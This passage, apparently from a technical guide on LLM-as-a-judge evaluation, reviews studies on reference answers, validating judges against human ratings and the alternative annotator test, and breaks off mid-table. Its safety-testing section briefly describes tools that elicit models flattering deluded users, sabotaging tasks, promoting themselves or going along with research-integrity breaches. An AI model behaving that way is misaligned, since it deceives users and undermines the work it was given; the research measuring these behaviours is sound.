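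*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared several grading methods with human grading and, where possible, with independently verifiable answers. A model that matched free-form answers to references was significantly more accurate than a judge without references. Answer matching was also a better measure of what models can write than many forms of multiple choice, where the model only picks from a list. The choice of method changed the ranking of leading models, and tests that had looked nearly solved became harder when models had to write the answers themselves.

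In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) separated the effect of a reference from the effect of source material. They used 500 pairs from HaluEval, a dataset in which each question has one correct answer and comes with a passage of relevant knowledge. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the passage nor the reference (chance is 0.5), 0.852 with the passage alone, and 0.919 with the reference alone. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because the correct answers in this test repeat the reference and so are easy to pass. The advantage was smaller on the false answers, of which the judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. So a judge given a short passage with the relevant knowledge can come close to one given a reference.

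### *No Free Labels*

Krumdick and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. They recruited nine analysts at a financial services company, who wrote 80 two-part conversations with a worked reference answer to each of the 160 questions. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. The set is called the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench). The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' chat test, with corrected reference answers.

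Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. Five of the six models also judged the answers under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with the human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human consensus when the judge graded one answer at a time.

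| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Every judge agreed with people most when it had the human-written reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five judges, was the worst without references. With human references, its agreement with people reached 0.63, well above GPT-4o's 0.47 without any. Both figures stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt. A team with good references can therefore get better grades from a small, cheap judge than from a much stronger model without them.

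The judges had also taken the test, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from the rest. When GPT-4o chose between two answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. With the human reference, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Without a reference, Phi 4's kappa on the questions it had got wrong was −0.08, no better than guessing. The human reference raised this to 0.75.

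This matters a great deal to a developer whose product and judge are about equally capable. The judge would often get the same questions wrong as the product, so it is least reliable on the answers that most need catching. GPT-4o, the best of the six models on BFF-Bench, answered only 68% of the questions correctly.

The usefulness of a reference depends on the method used to compare answers with it. On the same task of choosing between two answers, with the same human-written references, BLEU had a kappa of 0.15 and ROUGE 0.26. Both metrics score an answer by how much its wording overlaps with the reference, and a wrong answer about a lease can use much the same words as a right one.

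The experiment somewhat favours judges with references. The human graders also saw the references, and their instructions told them to treat each reference as correct even if they found an error in it. A judge with the reference therefore used the same standard as the human graders it was compared with, while a judge without it was marked wrong for accepting a sound answer that the reference did not cover. The analysts had chosen questions with unambiguous answers and had checked the references, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Dropping the disputed answers also made the task easier than ordinary grading for all the judges.

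### References written by models

Writing a reference by hand takes an hour per question, so many teams would rather have a model do it. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in their chat test. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got zero and said that the three points lie on a line.

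Writing its own reference helps a judge on questions it can answer correctly and hurts it on the others. When GPT-4o compared two answers using its own answer as a reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had got wrong. The drop makes sense, since an answer that shares the reference's mistake will look correct and a correct answer will look wrong.

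The result is much better if people check the model's answers first. The researchers took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, according to the human graders, and gave all five judges different references for them:

| Reference | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and judged correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
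| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by people to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error of the first two overlap, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. They advise developers to at least verify references, and consider verified model answers sufficient. However, a team can obtain verified model answers only for questions that some model gets right, and the judges needed references most on questions they could not answer. A stronger model may be able to answer those, but if no model can, a person must still write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a judge favours its own answers more when it wrote the reference.

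The kappa of 0.21 with wrong references shows mainly that judges use the reference they are given. A judge that followed a wrong reference perfectly would reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, and a judge that rejects everything has a kappa of zero. A random reference did not lower kappa in this way, presumably because an answer about bonds is obviously irrelevant to a question about leases, whereas a reference with one altered figure looks normal.

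For creative and professional writing, a human text isn't always the best reference. *RAVEL* started from professional writing and compared each text blind with the output of three models. In 10.5% of cases, a model's text was better and became the reference instead.

### Taking references away and adding more

Removing the reference lowered the judge's agreement with annotators' preferences on all four writing tasks in *RAVEL*. Besides falling on end-to-end writing and gap-filling, agreement fell from 88% to 64% when models had to expand an outline and from 90% to 64% when they had to revise a draft after criticism. Removing the rubric but keeping the reference lowered agreement less, by 10 to 20 points. On gap-filling, agreement was 72% without the reference and 76% without the rubric. That difference may amount to only two comparisons, because all the percentages are even numbers, which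 suggests about 50 comparisons per task. The drop on end-to-end writing is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample, though a prompt designed for grading without a reference might have done better than one with the reference removed.

Yim and colleagues varied the number of references from zero to three. Patients had sent questions with photographs of skin conditions or wounds, and practising doctors rated three models' answers. The table gives the average correlation between the judge's scores and the doctors' overall ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

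| Questions and judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Skin conditions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Wounds, GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The first reference helped both judges on both sets, and it more than doubled the correlation for skin conditions. Further references kept helping for wounds but not for skin. Yim and colleagues suspect that the dermatology references varied too much, since some questions had several quite different answers. If so, a third reference may show how widely doctors differ more than what a good answer needs. Even the highest correlation, 0.46, is only moderate. One doctor's reply to a patient is a less definitive reference than the $7,875 answer to the question about Abigail's expense.

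### Valid answers that the reference did not foresee

MORQA also tests how an LLM judge scores a good answer that differs from the references. Each wound question had three reference answers by doctors, and Yim and colleagues had GPT-4o grade one of them against the other two. The doctors' answers scored 0.55 out of 1 on average in English, though the human experts had accepted 97.5% of each other's answers. GPT-4o's own answers scored 0.61, though the experts gave them only 0.86. The judge therefore reversed the experts' ranking by placing the model above the doctors. The reversal was wider in Chinese, where the judge gave the doctors 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.78, while the experts gave them 0.975 and 0.66.

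The comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match while theirs had only two, and because GPT-4o was grading its own work. Neither problem explains why the doctors' scores were so low. If the experts were right, nearly all of these answers deserved close to full marks, but the judge gave them only a little over half.

The same fault can appear with short answers when the reference writer thought of only one acceptable answer. A study may randomise 60 people and analyse 54. If the reference for "participant count" is 60, a strict judge will fail 54, although a user might reasonably want either. Adding a second accepted answer to the reference or making the question more precise fixes this. For advice and other open-ended answers, nobody can list every acceptable version, and loosening the comparison until all of them pass would also let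 bad answers through.

### Giving the judge the source as well

A reference-based judge can also use the source text. Elicit asks its judge whether an extracted answer matches both the gold standard and the text of the paper. It found that using both gave more trustworthy results than using either alone. Elicit publishes no figures for this comparison, but the finding is plausible. When the answer is a dose, for example, the judge can take the expected dose from the reference and check added details, such as the number of tablets, against the paper.

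Elicit reports that verification by language models agreed with manual verification 89% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret on its own. The judge rated 94% of the software's answers as accurate. If the extractions in the earlier check were about as accurate, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people more than 89% of the time. And if the judge and a person would disagree on 11% of the answers it rated, the true accuracy could lie anywhere from 83%, if all the disagreements are bad answers that the judge passed, to 100%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true accuracy is probably nearer the middle of that range, but to show this Elicit would have to publish how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

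Kumar and colleagues also found that, on the HaluEval questions, giving the judge the reference along with the passage raised balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90, which is no better than the 0.92 it reached with the reference alone. The answers in that test are short and leave few extra details for the passage to confirm or refute, so this result does not contradict Elicit's experience with longer extractions.

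On news summaries, giving the judge a reference summary along with the article made it worse at spotting sentences with errors. Its balanced accuracy was 0.769 with only the article, but fell to 0.618 when it also got a correct, human-written summary, because the share of sound sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. With the human summary alone it scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither text. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to good summaries selecting different facts, so that the judge reports a faithful sentence as unsupported if the reference summary has no counterpart to it. They suspect that a judge with both texts compares the two short summaries because that is easier than searching the article, though they did not test this directly.

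This only appears to conflict with *RAVEL*, where a reference text greatly improved the grading of open-ended writing, because the judges had different tasks. In *RAVEL* the judge scored whole texts for quality, and a professional example gave it a standard to measure them by. Kumar and colleagues asked for factual errors, sentence by sentence, and the judge treated an example as if it were the evidence. They tested one judge on one set of summaries, although two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. A developer who supplies both a reference and a source can at least tell the judge in the prompt to use the reference to check whether the required fact is present and the source to check whether everything else is true.

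### When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge may have learned in training that the answer in the reference is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created this conflict deliberately with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference with a false one and wrote two answers to go with it, one that agreed with the new reference and one that gave the original fact. The judge's job was to go by the reference it had, so it should have passed the first answer and failed the second. In the "random" version, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same set. A question about a goalkeeper, with the answer Gianluigi Buffon, might get the name of somebody who never played football. The results on SciQ, a set of science questions, were the most dramatic:

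| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a random false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that ignored the reference and relied only on its own knowledge would get both answers wrong and score 0%. One that rejected both would score 50%, about what GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B scored. The detailed results fit this, since the judges lost the most accuracy by rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

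False references that sounded plausible caused less trouble. Replacing Buffon with another famous goalkeeper, for example, conflicts less with what a judge has learned. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell only to 77.1% with plausible false references. To confirm the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new reference, and the drop almost vanished. The judges could compare two answers well as long as the reference agreed with what they had learned. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

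Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their own results suggest that it is becoming less severe. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary version. Size alone didn't help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Only two reasoning models support this, so a developer should still test a new judge with a few altered references before relying on it.

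A reference can also conflict with the judge's training data outside experiments, because it may be correct but newer than that data, as when a country gets a new leader or a company changes its refund policy. A judge that relies on its training data will then mark up-to-date answers as wrong. On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change, GPT-4o's score as a judge fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when it was given random false references.

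If the reference is wrong, a judge that overrules it reaches the right verdict. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this several times. One of their deliberately wrong references swapped the definitions of an annuity, which pays a regular income, and an IRA, an American retirement account. GPT-4o identified the reference as incorrect and passed an answer with the right definitions, even though it had been told in its prompt that the reference was always correct. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical tests, that some newer judges can use their own knowledge to correct poor references, and called this both a benefit and an issue.

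When some verdicts compare an answer with the reference and others compare it with the judge's memory, the developer no longer knows what the score measures. A plain "Correct" doesn't show which comparison the judge made. The instructions in *No Free Labels* told human graders to report any error they found in the reference in a separate note, but still grade as if the reference were correct. The same approach should work for models. A judge with a similar note field would help the team find bad references without silently changing the test.

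### Whether stronger judges still need references

If a judge can answer every question in a test, a reference adds little. Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, a score out of 1 that is high only if a judge passes most of the good answers and few of the bad ones. The human reference raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.83 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, and from 0.34 to 0.84 on the rest. As models improve, they can answer more of the questions. All five judges in that experiment date from 2024, and a current model could probably grade many of the BFF-Bench questions without a reference. But teams also replace easy questions with harder ones, and the products they test improve along with the judges. References remain valuable for questions the judge can't yet answer, and a team can find those by having the judge take the test first.

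General ability helps much less when the right answer depends on a particular document. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 check 1,100 claims with and without the documents the claims were about. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest. Without the documents, all three had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above chance. With them, all three scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The same should hold for Elicit's extraction questions. To check how much ashwagandha extract the participants in one trial took, any judge, however capable, needs either the paper or an answer from somebody who has read it.

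## Checking a judge against human ratings

When a judge grades without reference answers, its verdicts have to be checked against human ratings before they can be trusted. At Elicit, people score some answers and the team calculates how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement is low, the team changes the judge's prompt or model and compares again. Once agreement is satisfactory, the judge grades on its own.

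Elicit estimates that checking a judge against human ratings takes less than a day. That is realistic for short answers, since rating 200 of them at two minutes each takes one person just under seven hours. A judge that has to catch rare errors or satisfy several experts takes longer to check.

### From a sample of answers to a fixed judge

With a final test added, the procedure has six steps:

1. Sample answers that the product gave to real questions.
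2. Have people rate them by the judge's criteria, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Set some of the ratings aside.
4. Run the judge on the other answers, read the disagreements, revise the prompt or change the model, and repeat.
5. Run the finished judge once on the answers set aside, and report its true positive and true negative rates.
6. Fix the judge's model version and prompt, and let it run alone.

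People need to rate before they see the judge's verdict, because a plausible suggestion is hard to ignore. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster, but they adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers treated these labels as correct, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

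Having people recheck their disagreements with the judge can also inflate agreement. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, people labelled 138 responses blind, then re-examined and resolved every disagreement with the judge. The judge agreed with 94% of the resulting labels. Rechecking corrects human mistakes, but rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it, so the blind figure is worth reporting too.

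Advice differs on who should rate the answers. In hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, the team starts with one principal domain expert and refines the judge until it agrees with that expert acceptably often. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends a majority vote if three or more experts rate the answers. Using one expert is cheaper and probably more consistent, but the team can't tell how often a second expert would disagree.

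The ratings set aside in step 3 matter because a prompt revised until it fits 50 ratings will usually fit the next 50 less well. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each of which would agree with people on 85% of answers in the long run. On any particular 50 answers, some prompts will do better by luck. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will agree with people on about 92% of the answers on average, and the team will choose that prompt and report that figure. Real prompts for the same judge share many errors, so luck adds less than this. But revision adds its own bias, because a rule written to fix one answer raises agreement on that answer whether or not it helps with others.

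The consultant Hamel Husain, in a guide copied on SkillsMP, recommends keeping 40% to 45% of the labelled answers for the final test and using them only once. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) likewise diagnosed a judge of summaries on development data, revised only the rubric, and then compared the old and new versions on untouched ratings. If the final result is disappointing and the team revises the judge again, the ratings used in that test become development data and the next test needs new ones.

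Step 6 makes it harder to change a judge. A team that changes the judge's model or prompt has to repeat the comparison with people, and scores from before and after the change are harder to compare. Elicit calls its choices "sticky" for this reason, and in 2024 it was still using older versions of GPT-4 to check data extraction. A change the team did not make can do more damage. At MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, a vendor upgraded the model behind a judge of factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the answers had not become worse. A new version of the product may also need new ratings, even if the judge stays the same.

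### How many ratings a team needs

In the earlier example, 20 bad answers were too few to tell whether the judge catches one bad answer in seven or one in two. The table below shows how slowly the interval for this rate narrows as the number of bad answers grows. The intervals use the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions. Rating more good answers would not narrow the interval, because the rate depends only on the bad ones.

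| Bad answers in the sample | Caught by the judge | 95% interval for the true negative rate | Ratings needed if 10% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% | 200 |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% | 500 |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% | 4,000 |

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 rated pairs of inputs and outputs. If a tenth of the outputs are bad, 50 pairs contain about five bad ones, and a judge that caught all five might still have a true negative rate as low as 57%. A set this small can expose a broken judge but can't show that a judge is good at finding errors.

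Some samples contain very few bad answers. In a validation sample for *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), people found only three of 105 responses inaccurate, and the judge missed all three.

The obvious remedy is to oversample bad answers, and Husain advises 30 to 50 examples each of passes and failures even if failures are much rarer in practice. But the way the team finds the bad answers can distort its estimate of how many the judge catches. Suppose the product has given 10,000 answers and the judge behaves as in the example. It rejects 400 answers, of which 300 are bad, and passes 9,600, of which 700 are bad. If people rate 100 of the rejected answers and 100 of the passed ones, they will find about 75 bad answers among the rejected and 7 among the passed. From these counts, the team would conclude that the judge caught 75 of 82 bad answers, or 91%, when it actually caught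 300 of 1,000, or 30%.

The judge actually catches 30% of the bad answers. To estimate this from the sample, the team has to weight each rating by the number of answers it represents, which is 4 for each rejected answer and 96 for each passed one. This gives 300 bad answers caught and 672 missed, or 31% caught. But the estimate depends on just seven missed answers in the sample, and its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 48%. Sampling by the judge's verdict therefore gives a precise measure of how often its rejections are right, but a much less precise one of how many bad answers it misses.

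To find more of the missed answers, a team needs a signal other than the judge's verdict, such as user complaints, question types known to be hard, or a second judge. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, used Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge to regrade 3,000 responses that a DeepSeek model had graded. The two judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict.

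DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of the responses when the judges' agreements and disagreements were weighted by how common they were in the full set. Without the weights, the figure would have been about 76%, because the judges disagreed on half of the labelled responses but only 8% of the full set. The published figures also imply that Claude made the same mistake on more than half of the responses DeepSeek got wrong, so labelling only the disagreements would have missed most of DeepSeek's errors.

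If experts are too scarce to rate many answers, a team can test a judge on answers made worse on purpose. In *EvalSense*, a toolkit from NHS England, Dejl and Pearson (2026) had a model rewrite clinical notes in three ways: keeping the meaning, changing it slightly, and changing it a lot. A good evaluator should score the three versions in that order. The average correlation with the correct order was at least 0.92 for every judge-based method, but only 0.05 to 0.32 for the word-overlap measures, BLEU and the ROUGE measures. The check therefore ruled out the word-overlap measures but hardly distinguished between the judges.

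A related check is whether the judge gives a better system higher scores. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) simulated judges of known quality and found this check too easy to pass. Even the worst judge's scores, which were noisy and biased on 80 of 100 items, showed a statistically significant difference between two systems two points apart on a 30-point scale. Deliberately bad answers are therefore useful for rejecting a judge, but a judge that passes still has to be tested on the errors that real products make.

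### What counts as good enough

How often a judge should agree with human raters depends on the task. Two people checking a dose against a paper should almost always agree, but they may often differ when rating the tone of a reply. Amram and colleagues point out that a team with ratings from only one expert can tell which of two judges is closer to that expert, but not how close a good judge should be.

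An older approach is to compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, their set of chat comparisons. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, makes the same kind of comparison. Six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each response. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 between the people.

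*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models give in when someone attacks their position. On the 30 items that two people labelled, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the people and the judge. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases, which may be right. But a judge can match people who often disagree with each other without being very accurate, and 30 items are too few to rule out that the judge was clearly worse than a person.

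### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a second person into a statistical test of whether a team that needs another rater would do about as well using the judge. The test needs at least three human raters and at least 30 items, though Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items.

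Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and the judge each rate the same 100 answers as pass or fail. The test first leaves out Ana and checks whether she or the judge matches Ben and Chloe better. If Ben, Chloe and the judge pass an answer and Ana fails it, the judge is closer on that answer. If Ana and the judge give the same verdict, they tie. For scores such as one to five, the test compares how far Ana's and the judge's scores are from Ben's and Chloe's.

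The test then calculates ρ_judge, the share of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and ρ_Ana, the share on which Ana matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both. If the judge is closer on 5 of 100 answers, Ana is closer on 15, and they tie on 80, then ρ_judge is 0.85 and ρ_Ana is 0.95.

Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, it does not have to be quite as good. The test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human's share, and the judge wins against Ana if

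ρ_judge > ρ_Ana − ε

by a statistically significant margin, which a paired t-test decides. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most to replace and are usually the most reliable.

The test repeats this comparison with Ben left out, then with Chloe left out. A judge now has three chances to win by luck, so the test applies a correction (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure) that requires stronger evidence for each win. The winning rate is the share of raters the judge beats, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5, which means beating at least two of the three raters here.

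The allowance can decide whether a judge passes. If the results for Ana, Ben and Chloe all look like Ana's, the judge passes if the three are experts and fails if they are crowd workers. It passes in the first case even though each expert was closer than the judge three times as often as the reverse. A judge can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, without being as good as a person. On the test's own datasets, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. Anyone who reports a pass should also report the allowance and why they chose it.

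Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. The table below shows how many models passed with a plain prompt. Two of the models could not process the images in the last two datasets.

| Dataset and task | Human raters | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
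| Framing: yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| WAX: how two associated words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: the better of two chats | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
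| Lesion: features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

On SummEval, two models passed once their prompts included four rated examples. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed to equal human experts, no prompt was enough. But MT-Bench has only 120 comparisons with about two raters each, so in most cases the test compared the judge and the left-out expert with a single remaining person. These data are too limited to show whether the judges were good or bad.

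The SummEval results also showed a weakness in the test. Human raters gave summaries the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model whose scores had the weakest correlation with human scores on the dataset, passed the test on consistency. It was the only model to give the top mark about as often as the human raters did, while the others gave it about 30% of the time. This is the same problem as with the judge that passes everything. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight, and they recommend testing each criterion separately.

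The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures agreement with and without the replacement. By default, the judge passes if the data show with confidence that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters passed, compared with under 5% of those that were less accurate.

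Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets and found that the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Eleven of the models were small open ones, which lowers the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. When each judge used its best prompt, the overall pass rate rose to 47%, but the prompts were chosen and tested on the same items, so some of that rise may be luck.

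One dataset, a set of small photographs, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When people hardly agree, a judge that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2 on a scale like kappa's. Even a judge that passes can be slightly too lenient or too strict on average, so its scores need a statistical correction.

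### MagicSchool's 21 judges

For commercial teams, the more immediate problem is often that a judge raises more flags than anyone can review. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool dealt with this. Its judges flag possible failures, such as mishandled student safety, excessive praise or a cut-off answer, for analysts to review. The team had a second model re-examine 140,000 flags from six months of use, and it failed to confirm 94% of them.

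The team chose a model for each of 21 judges. It ran most of the judges several times, counting a failure only if every run agreed, and rewrote most of the instructions so that only clear and serious problems failed. It compared the judges before and after these changes on 2,482 synthetic test cases. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were real. Precision, the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.6% to 49%.

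A judge can have high precision by flagging almost nothing, so the team also wrote 570 blatant failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. After the changes, the judges caught all of them. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but a judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team did not measure how many moderate failures the judges now miss under the softer instructions.

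The exact precision figures are somewhat uncertain because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement. It also checked the original 4,002 flags with a mix of fixed rules and human review, but reviewed all of the final 88 by hand. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off answers, which are among the easiest to recognise. Still, no plausible error in the audit would account for a drop from 4,002 flags to 88, and analysts can read 88 flags. The improvement in what the judges find is less certain than the reduction in false alarms.

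### Judges in safety testing

Safety researchers depend on human ratings more than most developers do, because they often measure behaviour that has no reference answer. Nobody can specify in advance the correct course of a long conversation in which a model might flatter a deluded user or sabotage a task, so a person or an LLM judge has to read the conversation and decide how bad the model's behaviour was.

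Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, generates such conversations automatically and has a judge score each from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model showed the behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) first refined the judge's instructions by reading transcripts, then labelled 40 transcripts by hand to test the judge. Of the 11 judge models they compared, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

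Agreement was best for very low and very high scores. This suits Bloom's main measure, the share of conversations that score at least 7, better than it would suit an average of all scores. But with 40 transcripts, the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts also cover 12 behaviours, and about three per behaviour is too few to show that the judge can recognise any one of them. Gupta and colleagues add that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the instructions using those models' mistakes.

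They also tested Bloom as a whole on models with known behaviour. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the scores with those of the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong trait, though real misbehaviour may be subtler than instructed behaviour.

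Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's framework for finding out why a judge and people disagree. It uses a regression that estimates several causes of a score at once. For a comparison of two systems, A and B, it can take this form:

φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM

Here φ is the underlying quality score, which the model converts into marks from 1 to 10. G is +1 if the judge gave the mark and −1 if a person did, and M is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. β₁ measures whether the judge is more generous than people overall, β₂ whether A's answers score higher than B's, and β₃ whether the judge favours A more than people do. A judge equally harsh to both systems has a negative β₁ and a β₃ near zero, so its marks are too low but it still ranks the systems correctly. If A and the judge are the same model, a positive β₃ suggests self-preference.

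Researchers can add terms for answer length, individual graders or particular questions. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, which matters when only a hundred or so answers have human marks. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the framework with simulated data, so their paper shows what the framework can detect but not how large these biases are in real judges.

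Human checks in safety testing can also show which cases are hardest for a judge. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request. Agreement between judges and people was lowest for covert requests, and so was agreement among the people. Sampling each framing equally let the researchers see this drop, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

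## How long and how far a validated judge can be trusted

A meta-evaluation covers one judge model with one prompt, grading the kind of answers that people rated. Teams will want to rely on the result for months, but in that time the product improves, vendors release new models, and new customers write in other languages. Any of these changes can take the judge outside the tested conditions, and researchers have measured how much several of them matter.

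### Systems of similar quality

Developers mostly use a judge to compare two nearly identical systems, such as this week's and last week's versions of a product, but published checks of judges usually cover systems that differ far more. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this mismatch on eight popular automatic evaluators. They compared each evaluator's ranking of language models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

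The evaluator AlpacaEval has a judge compare each system's answers with those of one fixed model. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Researchers call the fixed model a "reference", but no person wrote or verified its answers.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. They calculated it for all systems, then only for pairs with scores within two points of each other, or half a point on MT-Bench. Recent papers report improvements of about this size.

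| Evaluator | Tau, all systems | Tau, nearly equal systems |
|---|---|---|
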